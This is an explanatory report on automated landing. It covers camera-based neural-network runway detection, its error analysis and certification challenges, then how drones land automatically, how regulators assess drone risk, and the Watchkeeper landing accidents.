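In the last stage, the software uses the surveyed coordinates of the runway corners and the properties of the lens to estimate the aircraft's position and attitude. It searches for the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between where the corners would appear in the image and where the network found them. Four corners give eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each. Position and attitude have six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for checking.

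*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a system that passes this position to a Kalman filter rather than directly to the autopilot. A Kalman filter is a standard program that combines readings from several sensors and gives more weight to those with smaller expected errors.

### What an error of two pixels does

If each pixel of a camera covers 0.02 degrees, the near end of a 150 ft wide runway looks 43 pixels wide from an aircraft 10,000 ft from the threshold. If the network puts one near corner 2 pixels too far out, the runway looks 45 pixels wide, as it would from about 450 ft closer. The software calculates height from the distance and the angle down to the runway, so its height estimate is too low by the same proportion, about 4.4%, or 26 ft.

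If another sensor supplies the distance, the apparent width no longer matters. A corner that is 2 pixels too high or too low then changes the calculated height by only 7 ft. The table repeats both calculations for points closer to the runway, on a 3-degree path that crosses the threshold at 50 ft.

| Distance to threshold | True height | Height error, distance from the camera | Height error, distance from another sensor |
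|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ft | 574 ft | 26 ft | 7 ft |
| 5,000 ft | 312 ft | 7 ft | 3.5 ft |
| 2,000 ft | 155 ft | 1.4 ft | 1.4 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 102 ft | 0.5 ft | 0.7 ft |

The example is simpler than a real system, which fits all the corners at once, and it assumes that the inertial sensors give the exact pitch. It still shows why camera guidance improves during most of the approach.

The improvement ends when the near corners leave the picture. If the picture extends 12 degrees below the horizon, this happens about 310 ft before the threshold, just over a second before the flare. On a long runway, the far corners are then 10,000 ft away, and an error of 2 pixels again puts the height estimate off by 7 ft. An error of that size is a good reason to keep the radio altimeter. With the flare formula from the first section, a height reading that stayed 7 ft too high would raise the touchdown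 rate from 2 to 3.4 ft per second. A reading 7 ft too low would stretch the flare from 9 seconds to 14 and move the touchdown almost 1,300 ft further along the runway.

Another remedy, from Airbus researchers, is to detect the runway's edges as well as its corners. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) trained YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, to find five lines on each runway. An edge can still be useful when both its ends are out of the picture. From 50 ft above the centreline, each side of a 150 ft wide runway appears tilted 56 degrees from the vertical, and from 40 ft the tilt is 62 degrees. The same change in height moves the far corners by only about 3 pixels, so the edges are a much better measure of height during the flare. The edges do not show how far along the runway the aircraft is, so the system needs at least one other feature for that.

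### Detecting a wrong answer

An autopilot needs to know how far it can trust each position. Valentin and colleagues therefore had their network predict the size of its own error for each corner. During training, they penalised both inaccurate corners and badly judged errors. In a simple version for one coordinate, the penalty is

½ × (actual error ÷ predicted error)² + ln(predicted error).

If the actual error is 3 pixels, the penalty is 4.5 for predicting 1 pixel, 2.3 for predicting 10, and 1.6 for predicting 3. Over many images, the network gets the lowest total penalty by predicting large errors for difficult images and small ones for easy images.

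This works only on images similar to those in training. On an unfamiliar scene, the network can be badly wrong and still predict a tiny error. Valentin and colleagues added a separate check, adapted from one that satellite receivers use to find a faulty satellite. The software calculates the aircraft's position, works out where the corners should appear from there, and compares this with where the network put them. If one corner is badly wrong, no position fits all four, and the software rejects the result.

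The check has only two spare measurements, so it misses any error that looks like a real change of position. For example, if the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners fit perfectly. Comparing the result with satellite navigation would expose that mistake, but the camera would then no longer be working independently.

A different method, conformal prediction, widens the network's answer by a margin based on its past errors. If a margin of 8 pixels would have been enough in 95% of a separate set of images, the system adds 8 pixels around each new detection. The 95% figure holds only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions as that set. Raising the figure takes more data, and guaranteeing no more than one failure in a million images takes at least 999,999 images to set the margin.

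### What the tests have shown

Airbus ran its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project from 2018 to 2020. Stoschek reports in *Closed Loop Autonomous Flight Milestone* that software from Acubed's Wayfinder team guided an A350-1000 to automatic landings at Toulouse in April 2020. Airbus had already used image recognition in place of an ILS for automatic take-offs.

The project made more than 500 flights, but about 450 of them only collected video. Airbus (2020) describes six flights that tested the automatic functions, each with five take-offs and landings, for a total of about 30 landings. Airbus called them a world first, and they showed that the idea works on a large airliner. It did not publish the touchdown errors or weather conditions, so outsiders cannot compare the landings with the certification limits. Its later DragonFly tests also used cameras. Another Airbus project,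 Optimate, dealt with movement on the ground and ended in October 2026 after 500 hours of trials (Comoglio, 2026, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*).

The FAA worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on a camera system for small aircraft. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes 18 approaches over two flights in Florida in a Cessna 182, with FAA researchers present. The network estimated the angles of the runway's edges and the point where they seem to meet, which helps when trees hide a corner. It recognised runways it had not seen in training as well as familiar ones, according to a company release published by AVweb (2022). The developers judged that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Some of the approaches deliberately tested difficult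 conditions, which makes the result more useful than one from 18 routine approaches.

Flights are expensive, so most research uses collections of images. The best-known public collection is LARD (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). Most of its pictures are synthetic. The program that draws them already has the positions of the virtual camera and the runway, so it can mark the runway's corners automatically. A smaller set of hand-labelled footage from real landings is used to test whether a network also works on real pictures. *LARD 2.0* (2026) enlarges the collection. The paper describes landing by camera alone as technically feasible, but notes that most studies use private data or a single simulator and seldom define in detail the conditions they cover.

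Valentin and colleagues tested their network on LARD and reported prediction errors of less than a pixel. For a camera like the one in the example, a 1-pixel error would produce height errors about half as large as those in the table. However, their result covers only individual images, and no aircraft flew with the system.

Fritsch and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using real approach pictures taken by day and night. They trained the network on 6,730 images from 95 airports and used 683 images from ten other airports for the final test. Adding the lines did not make the corners less accurate or noticeably slow the network, which found runway lines better than two general-purpose line detectors. The researchers did not calculate the effect on the aircraft's estimated position. Their scoring is also fairly lenient. On a runway that covers 100 by 100 pixels, a line can be about 3 pixels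 out at each end and still pass the loosest threshold.

The clearest error figures come from a much cruder network. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the FAA, studies a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centreline after touchdown. The network came from earlier research at Stanford, where researchers shrank each simulated picture to 8 by 16 pixels to make the network easier to analyse. The scores below are average squared errors, with the errors in sideways position and heading added together.

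| Training images | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast skies | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A network trained only on afternoon pictures did 21 times worse at night on the same simulated runway. Training on all conditions helped a great deal, but night remained the hardest. If the scores are in metres and degrees, as the report's definitions suggest, the best network's typical sideways error was at most 1.9 m in the afternoon and 4 m at night. Ordinary autoland must keep the standard deviation of its touchdown position to about 3 m. A modern network using full-size pictures should do far better, but it could depend just as much on what its training data included.

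### Why the usual software rules do not fit

DO-178C depends on tracing code to requirements, which is impossible for a neural network. Even the tiny one in the table has more than 2,000 learned numbers, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "find the centreline at night". *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies writing new rules for machine learning, identifies this lack of traceability as a central gap in current certification.

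Testing every line of code does not help much either. A network's code mostly repeats multiplication and addition, and a single picture may be enough to run all of it. The mistakes are in the numbers the network learned, and may also be in the data if the developers left out wet runways or marked corners in the wrong place. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) likewise distinguishes between functions that engineers code from requirements and functions that a computer infers from data. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* states that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning systems.

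Engineers can still check much of the system under DO-178C, because the geometry calculations, the Kalman filter and the code that runs the network are conventional software.

### What could replace them

EASA and Daedalean developed a W-shaped process for neural networks in two joint studies, and Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to their landing system. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W-shaped process adds a loop in the middle, in which developers set requirements for the data, train the network and check that it works on new data. They check it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, where it may behave slightly differently.

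The developers first have to define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as distances, runway types, light and visibility. They then have to show that the data cover the combinations of those conditions, which is hard because there are so many. Six variables divided into ten ranges each give a million combinations. The 6,730 training images of Fritsch and colleagues would cover less than 1% of them, even if every image showed a different combination.

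Data quality also depends on how the pictures are split between training and testing. If the same airport appears in both, the network may do well in testing by remembering the scenery. Fritsch and colleagues avoided this by using different airports for each.

Mathematicians can put a limit on how much worse a network will do on new images than on those already tested. These generalisation bounds assume the images are independent, but images from the same approach are not. Suppose a network made no serious error on Fritsch's 683 test images. If the images were independent, its error rate would be below 0.44%, at 95% confidence. But the images came from 38 approaches, and if a network tends to succeed or fail on a whole approach, the limit is 7.6%. If it tends to succeed or fail on a whole airport, the ten airports count as only ten tests, and the limit is 26%. Because of this problem, Balduzzi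 and colleagues measured how long errors persisted from one image to the next.

Persistent errors also make the Kalman filter less effective. Averaging 100 pictures with independent errors makes the error ten times smaller, but if low sun shifts the apparent edge of the runway in every picture, averaging does not remove that shift.

Runtime monitors can reject pictures unlike those in training. Paul and colleagues put such a monitor in front of each network and used three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Using three cameras protects against a broken or dirty lens, but much less against a weakness in training if all three feed the same kind of network. When a monitor rejects a picture, its network produces no output. If the monitors rejected the pictures from all three cameras, the aircraft would lose its steering guidance, which the assessment rates as catastrophic, the same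 as wrong guidance.

A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on the fallback available when it detects a problem. On the approach, the fallback could be a go-around, an ILS or a pilot who can see the runway. During the rollout, a go-around may no longer be possible.

Paul and colleagues also tried a broader kind of safety argument, which the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards do not suit. The developer has to show that the intended behaviour is right, that the system behaves as intended in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else it does is harmless. This organises the evidence clearly, but the developer still has to find it.

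### Where the rules stand

No regulator has finished rules that would let a manufacturer certify a neural network as an airliner's main landing guidance. The standard from SAE and EUROCAE (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe) is probably the closest to completion. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

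The first issue of the new standard, when published, will not cover this use. It applies to networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C. Paul and colleagues put their runway alignment system at Level A, which is two levels stricter. A manufacturer could use the standard for a camera system only if other equipment made the camera system's failures much less serious.

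EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They are a response to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends them as a general framework it can extend across aviation. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular fields. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its more detailed guidance.

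In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that it wants evidence in proportion to the risk and that using AI does not justify lower safety expectations. It sorts AI systems into levels by how much people are involved. A camera-based autoland system supervised by a pilot would probably be Level 2, in which the system acts under human oversight, and one that landed with no pilot able to act would be Level 3. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, which fits the evidence on pilots as a backup.

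The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan that requires developers to demonstrate safety before use but contains no certification limits. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports, the roadmap separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because the second kind could become less safe after approval. A landing network would almost certainly be fixed. A later FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

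Official forecasts have become more cautious. In 2021, EASA's timeline had fully autonomous airline flights by 2035, according to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021). Three years later, the date was around 2050, according to Weitering's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). The FAA gives no dates.

### How far the evidence is from the limits

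The table shows the most that each set of tests could prove, at 95% confidence, if every attempt had succeeded.

| Evidence or requirement | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| About 30 ATTOL landings | Below 10% |
| 18 approaches in Florida | Below 15% |
| Ten new airports in the test by Fritsch and colleagues | Below 26% |
| Limit for landing too long | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Limit for an unannounced fault that prevents a safe landing or go-around | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

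This does not mean that camera systems fail 10% of the time. Test flights alone cannot prove that ordinary autoland meets its limits either, but a camera is harder to simulate than an ILS. An ILS gives the autopilot two numbers, and engineers have measured the errors in them for decades. A camera supplies a million pixels or more, and a simulator would have to reproduce glare, snow, worn paint and dirty glass well enough to cause the same mistakes that real conditions do. Until someone shows that a simulator can do this, even a million simulated pictures are weak evidence about rare failures.

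A camera could be useful much sooner as a check on other guidance. At Munich in 2011, the 777 was already below the cloud when the localizer signal went wrong, so a camera would have had a view of the runway. If a camera detected 99 out of 100 such errors in time, it would cut the risk from them by a factor of 100 without having to meet a one-in-a-billion limit by itself.

The camera would also have to avoid interrupting good landings. With a fail-passive autoland, its false alarms would have to be rarer than the one disconnection in 1,000 approaches that EASA allows. Showing this would take about 3,000 approaches without a false alarm. An airline with 300 aircraft could record that many in a few days by running the cameras on normal flights, disconnected from the autopilot. Proving that the camera catches real errors would take longer, because disturbed beams are rare and engineers would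 have to create most of them on purpose.

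## How do automated landings of drones differ from those of airliners?

A drone can land itself with equipment that would not be good enough for an airliner, because a crash would kill nobody on board. Regulators instead limit the danger to people on the ground and in other aircraft. Designers can therefore plan for some crashes, and one person can supervise many drones at once. This approach is less suitable for drones that carry passengers.

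### Small delivery drones

A drone that can hover avoids most of what makes an airliner's landing difficult. It needs no flare or rollout, and it can stop above its pad, correct its position and then descend slowly.

Many delivery drones never land at the customer's home. Wing, a sister company of Google, lowers parcels on a line from a hovering drone. Zipline's older fixed-wing drones drop theirs by parachute and fly back to base, where a wire catches a hook on the tail. Both methods keep the propellers away from people and pets, and the drones land only where the company can keep the area clear.

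Some drones combine vertical and cruising flight. Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB (2025), describe a 52 kg civil drone with six motors for vertical take-off and landing and two more for cruising at 60 knots.

A delivery drone follows a stored route, so its supervisor watches it rather than steering it. If the radio link fails, the drone can continue, return to base or land at a site chosen beforehand, depending on its program.

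Delivery companies already fly drones commercially in several countries. In the United States, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly where no pilot or observer can see them, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an article by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Large aeroplanes flown from the ground

A large drone that uses a runway must land much like an airliner. One example is Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone that the French company Thales supplied to the British Army. It weighs up to 500 kg and has an 11 m wingspan. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), an official accident report, describes the drone's landing system in detail.

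A radar beside the runway tracks a beacon on the drone, and the ground station sends the measured position to the drone by radio. If the radar fails, the drone uses satellite navigation. It descends at 3 degrees and about 55 knots until it is 7 m above the runway, then halves the slope. The drone flies so slowly that this simple flare is enough, cutting its descent rate from 4.9 to 2.4 ft per second, which is gentle enough for touchdown. The drone has no wheel brakes and stops when a hook catches a cable.

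A pilot, a payload operator and a captain supervise this one aircraft from a converted shipping container. They can order it to land or abort the landing, but the onboard computer moves the controls.

If the link fails and does not return, Watchkeeper flies to an emergency recovery site stored in its plan. If the link fails during a landing, the aircraft normally aborts the landing first. If it loses both the link and satellite navigation, it estimates its position from its last reliable fix and its inertial sensors, according to a later Defence Safety Authority report (2019).

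Not every military drone lands automatically. US Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand, using a camera in its nose, while the US Army's closely related Gray Eagle lands itself. Landing by hand usually requires a crew near the runway, because a link through a high-orbit satellite adds a delay of about half a second between what the pilot sees and the aircraft's response, during which an aircraft sinking at 12 ft per second descends 6 ft.

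The Californian company Reliable Robotics has converted a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aeroplane, to taxi, take off and land automatically under a remote pilot's supervision. The aeroplane flew with nobody on board in November 2023. The FAA had accepted the company's certification plan earlier that year, which settled what the company had to prove but did not approve the aircraft.

In August 2026, the FAA, the state of Louisiana and the manufacturer Elroy Air completed a cargo demonstration with a remotely piloted, hybrid-electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) calls it a first, but a demonstration is still far from routine service.

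### Passengers but no pilot

The Chinese company EHang makes the EH216-S, a passenger drone with two seats, 16 propellers and no pilot controls. It flies a stored route between prepared pads while staff watch from a control centre. China's aviation authority approved the design in October 2023. In March 2025, it allowed the first two companies to operate the drone commercially, initially for short sightseeing flights.

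Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger aircraft for the American market. The current design first flew in December 2025, with nobody on board, and Wisk hopes to carry passengers around the end of the decade. Supervisors on the ground could order a diversion or a go-around but would not steer by hand.

Both aircraft must be able to finish a flight without the radio link. They have fewer choices than a delivery drone, because an emergency landing that destroys the aircraft could kill the passengers. They also cannot wait long for fog to lift or for someone to clear a blocked pad. The EH216-S can stay in the air for only about 25 minutes, compared with about 14 hours for Watchkeeper.

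### How regulators count the risk

European authorities assess many drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It covers flights that are too risky for the simplest drone rules but do not need full aircraft certification. Flights that carry passengers do need certification, so SORA does not apply to aircraft like EHang's.

EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets SORA's target at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA chose this figure so that drones would be no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft are.

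The operator first finds the flight's ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A drone up to 3 m across, flying over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, starts in class 6. The operator can lower this by one class if buildings would protect most people, and by one or two more if the drone has something like a parachute to soften the impact, according to Norway's aviation authority, CAA Norway. If each mitigation lowers it by one class, the flight drops to class 4.

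A separate class covers the risk of hitting another aircraft. Together, the two classes set an assurance level from I to VI, with each level requiring stronger evidence than the one below. A class 4 flight in quiet airspace needs level III, which corresponds to losing control about once in 1,000 flight hours, compared with once in a million for level VI. A flight likely to encounter other aircraft needs level VI even if almost nobody lives below.

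A drone flight's risk class can depend on which population figure is used. Suppose a drone spends 57 minutes over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre and three minutes over a town with 3,000. The average is 160, which would put the flight one class lower than the town's density would. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the engineering consultancy Egis, explains that averaging over a flight suits passengers, who are exposed to the risk throughout, better than people on the ground. Someone in the town is in danger only while the drone is overhead, and is no safer for the time it spends over farmland.

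### Deaths per million flight hours

The expected number of deaths on the ground is

crashes × area in which a crash can kill × people per unit of area × share of them unprotected.

Suppose, for illustration, that a light drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and that each crash kills anyone unprotected within an area of 10 m². In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.1 people on average. If only one person in ten is outdoors and the rest are protected by buildings, each crash causes 0.01 expected deaths. A million flight hours would therefore lead to 100 crashes and one expected death.

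When Watchkeeper 006 crashed, it slid about 120 m along the runway and its wings swept about 1,300 m², which gives a rough idea of the area for a larger drone. The airliner in the table carries 180 people and has one fatal accident in ten million hours, which kills everyone on board.

| Aircraft | People per km² below | Crashes per million hours | Expected deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
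| Light drone | 10 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Light drone | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 500 kg drone | 10 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 500 kg drone | 10,000 | 100 | 130 |
| 180-seat airliner | Not counted | 0.1 | 18 |

The light drone crashes 1,000 times as often as the airliner, but even over the city it causes only about one-eighteenth as many deaths. Over the countryside, it could crash another 1,000 times as often before it exceeded the European target. The 500 kg drone would be far too dangerous over a city at this crash rate, and the danger is probably greater than the table shows, because a heavy drone can also break through a roof.

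If airliners crashed as often per flight hour as these drones, the world's roughly 100 million airline flight hours a year would result in 10,000 crashes and 1.8 million deaths. A landing system that is safe enough for a drone can therefore be unacceptable for an airliner.

### What Part 108 would change

The FAA wants to replace most individual waivers with general rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 lb, according to AirData, which sells software to drone operators. A Caravan would be far too heavy to qualify. *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, lists package delivery, farming and surveying among the intended uses, but not carrying passengers.

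Like SORA, the proposal sets stricter conditions where more people live below. The company, rather than an individual pilot, would be responsible for flights, and its staff would oversee them without normally steering the drones. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards instead of going through the certification that an airliner needs.

The main dispute over the proposal is about collisions, not landings. Some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions to this near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) blames the dispute for the FAA missing President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026. The FAA had reopened public comment on the subject until 11 February, according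 to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*.

The FAA sent the final version of its Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, but this one was still under way on 3 December, after 146 days. The legal deadline for publication is 7 December.

### How Watchkeepers crashed on landing

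By 2019, five of the British Army's 54 Watchkeeper drones had crashed, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019). Three of them crashed during automatic landings. In two of those landings, the computer registered a touchdown before the drone had landed, and in the third it failed to register the actual touchdown.

Airliners have switches that detect weight on the landing gear. An earlier drone on which Watchkeeper was based had one too, but it sometimes failed, and rough landing strips could have damaged it. Thales therefore relied on software that worked in two steps:

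- When the laser altimeters read less than 1 m, the software started looking for a touchdown.
- It then subtracted the rate at which the nose was pitching from a measure of vertical acceleration. If the result stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second, it registered a touchdown.

The second step makes sense for a real landing, when the wheels jolt upwards and the nose drops. But a sharp nose-down movement in the air can produce the same result. For example, an acceleration measure of −4 and a pitch rate of −12 degrees per second give 8.

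The first landing crash was at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. The crew worried that a wet runway would interfere with the laser altimeters, so they selected "master override", which stops the drone from aborting a landing automatically. According to the trade news site FlightGlobal's report on the official inquiry, turbulence then caused the drone to detect a touchdown wrongly, and it pushed its nose down, as it would after landing, while still 10 to 15 ft up. The crew learned of the crash only from a call on the airport's radio frequency.

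The false touchdown was possible because the software had rejected the altimeters' readings. With master override on, it then began checking for a touchdown at 20 m instead of 1 m.

### Watchkeeper 006: on the ground at 325 feet

The drone Watchkeeper 006 crashed in fog at Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, on 2 November 2015. Visibility was 200 m, and the landing radar had failed, so the drone was using satellite navigation. Its lasers reflected off cloud just below it, giving false readings. On the first two approaches, these readings started the search for a touchdown, but the drone aborted each time because the rest of the landing sequence did not follow within 2.8 seconds.

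Each time, the crew saw a "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT" caution. On the second approach, they also briefly saw an "Air Jump" message, which meant the software had registered a touchdown followed by a bounce. They selected master override and tried again.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 62.0 | Landing mode starts at 362 ft, with the two lasers reading 0.34 m and 0.94 m |
| 60.8 | The nose dips to join the descent path and the software registers a touchdown |
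| 59.2 | The time limit expires, but master override prevents an abort |
| 58.5 | The software records the drone as on the ground, at 325 ft |
| 22.5 | The software rejects both laser altimeters, at 136 ft |
| 1.7 | The flare starts, 7 m above the runway |
| 1.5 | The tail surfaces start to push the nose down to give the front wheel grip |
| 0 | The drone hits the runway, 35 degrees nose down |

The software discarded the bad height readings but kept a false record based on them. The drone continued to fly the approach normally for almost a minute, but at the flare the false record caused the software to go straight to the actions that should follow a landing.

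The Defence Safety Authority inquiry identified three direct causes: using the laser height so early, cloud at that point, and flawed software logic. The lasers could measure accurately only up to about 50 m, and the drone was at 110 m. A second altimeter gave no protection because the same cloud caused false readings in both. Comparing their readings with the satellite height then would have exposed the error.

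The inquiry also found that the crew saw the attempt as safe and normal because a procedure existed for landing in low cloud. Following their checklist, they had already switched off the ground-proximity protection that might have aborted the first approach. The drone had enough fuel to fly for over seven more hours at its average rate of use, but the crew did not discuss waiting for a gap in the cloud. They did not expect conditions to improve quickly, and it would be dark within 90 minutes.

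The Army and Thales both described the Watchkeeper drone as "all-weather", according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability 'not true'*. The inquiry concluded that using the lasers in this way on such a system was unreasonable.

The accident should have been easier to prevent because the 2014 crash had already shown that a falsely detected touchdown with master override on could destroy a Watchkeeper. Other drones have had similar failures. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed on the same day during tests in Oregon. Rain had caused false laser readings, so the software registered a landing and stopped the motors about 200 ft above the ground.

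### The opposite error, and two losses at sea

On 13 June 2018, the drone Watchkeeper 050 touched down too far along the runway in West Wales, and its computer failed to register the landing. As it neared the end of the runway, it began an automatic go-around. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 m up, and it glided over a road and hit a tree near a school.

If the pilot had left the engine running, the drone would have completed the go-around and could have made another approach. The pilot had only seconds to decide whether the drone was climbing as programmed or because of another fault. The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed parts of the accident report before releasing it, partly to protect contractors' commercial interests, so outsiders cannot examine the full technical explanation.

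The other two Watchkeepers were not landing when they crashed into the sea in early 2017. One had repeated faults in its airspeed sensors during a trial in icing conditions. The other suffered a computer failure 20 minutes into a training flight, and inadequate training contributed, according to the Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*.

Richard Felton, the safety authority's former head, criticised both Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how the drone worked and for giving its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity", according to the defence publication Janes. The pilots on the ground could still override the automation at the wrong moment, and they had less information about what the aircraft was doing than they would have had on board.

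### Could airliners do the same?

Drones that land without a pilot on board are weak evidence that airliners could do so safely. Autoland can already control an airliner through landing, often with more redundancy than a drone has. An airliner's flare and rollout also have little in common with a hovering drone's descent onto a pad.

Airliner designers can learn more from drones about what happens before the landing than about the landing itself. Drone designers have had to decide in advance where an aircraft goes when it loses contact, how long it waits and when it stops trying to reconnect. An airliner would need the same kind of plan if its pilots could not act or if a remote pilot replaced one of them. Controllers could then predict its route even if nobody answered the radio.

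Drones also use similar sensors to airliners, and these can have similar faults. Watchkeeper's false height readings resemble the radio altimeter error at Amsterdam. In both cases, the software acted on a reading that another instrument could have contradicted.

The operator of a light drone can abandon its flight by stopping the motors, opening a parachute or sending it into an empty field. SORA gives credit for some of these measures. Nobody can sacrifice an airliner with 180 people on board, so its automation has to get it to a suitable runway despite faults, bad weather and low fuel.

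Watchkeeper 006 flew in airspace set aside for it, and no other aircraft was due at Boscombe Down when it returned. An airliner may have to join a stream of 47 arrivals an hour. The FAA is only beginning to study how drones could fit into such traffic. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes a follow-on research programme, announced in August, that will look at drones at airports and in controlled airspace.

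If one person watches 20 drones and each needs five minutes of help once every ten hours, there is about a one in seven chance that a second drone will need help while the supervisor is busy with the first. A delivery drone can hover, go home or land while it waits, but an airliner with a serious fault may not be able to wait five minutes. Fog or a failed radio link could also affect all 20 drones at once. Watchkeeper needed three people for one aircraft, so it is not evidence that staff can be saved.

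Cargo aeroplanes such as the converted Caravan would provide better evidence than either small drones or short sightseeing flights, because they use runways and share airspace with airliners, yet a crash kills nobody on board. But a hundred of them, each making six landings a day, would need almost 14 years to reach three million landings. If none ended in a crash, that would show with 95% confidence that the crash rate was below one in a million landings, a limit still ten times the old British target for airliners.
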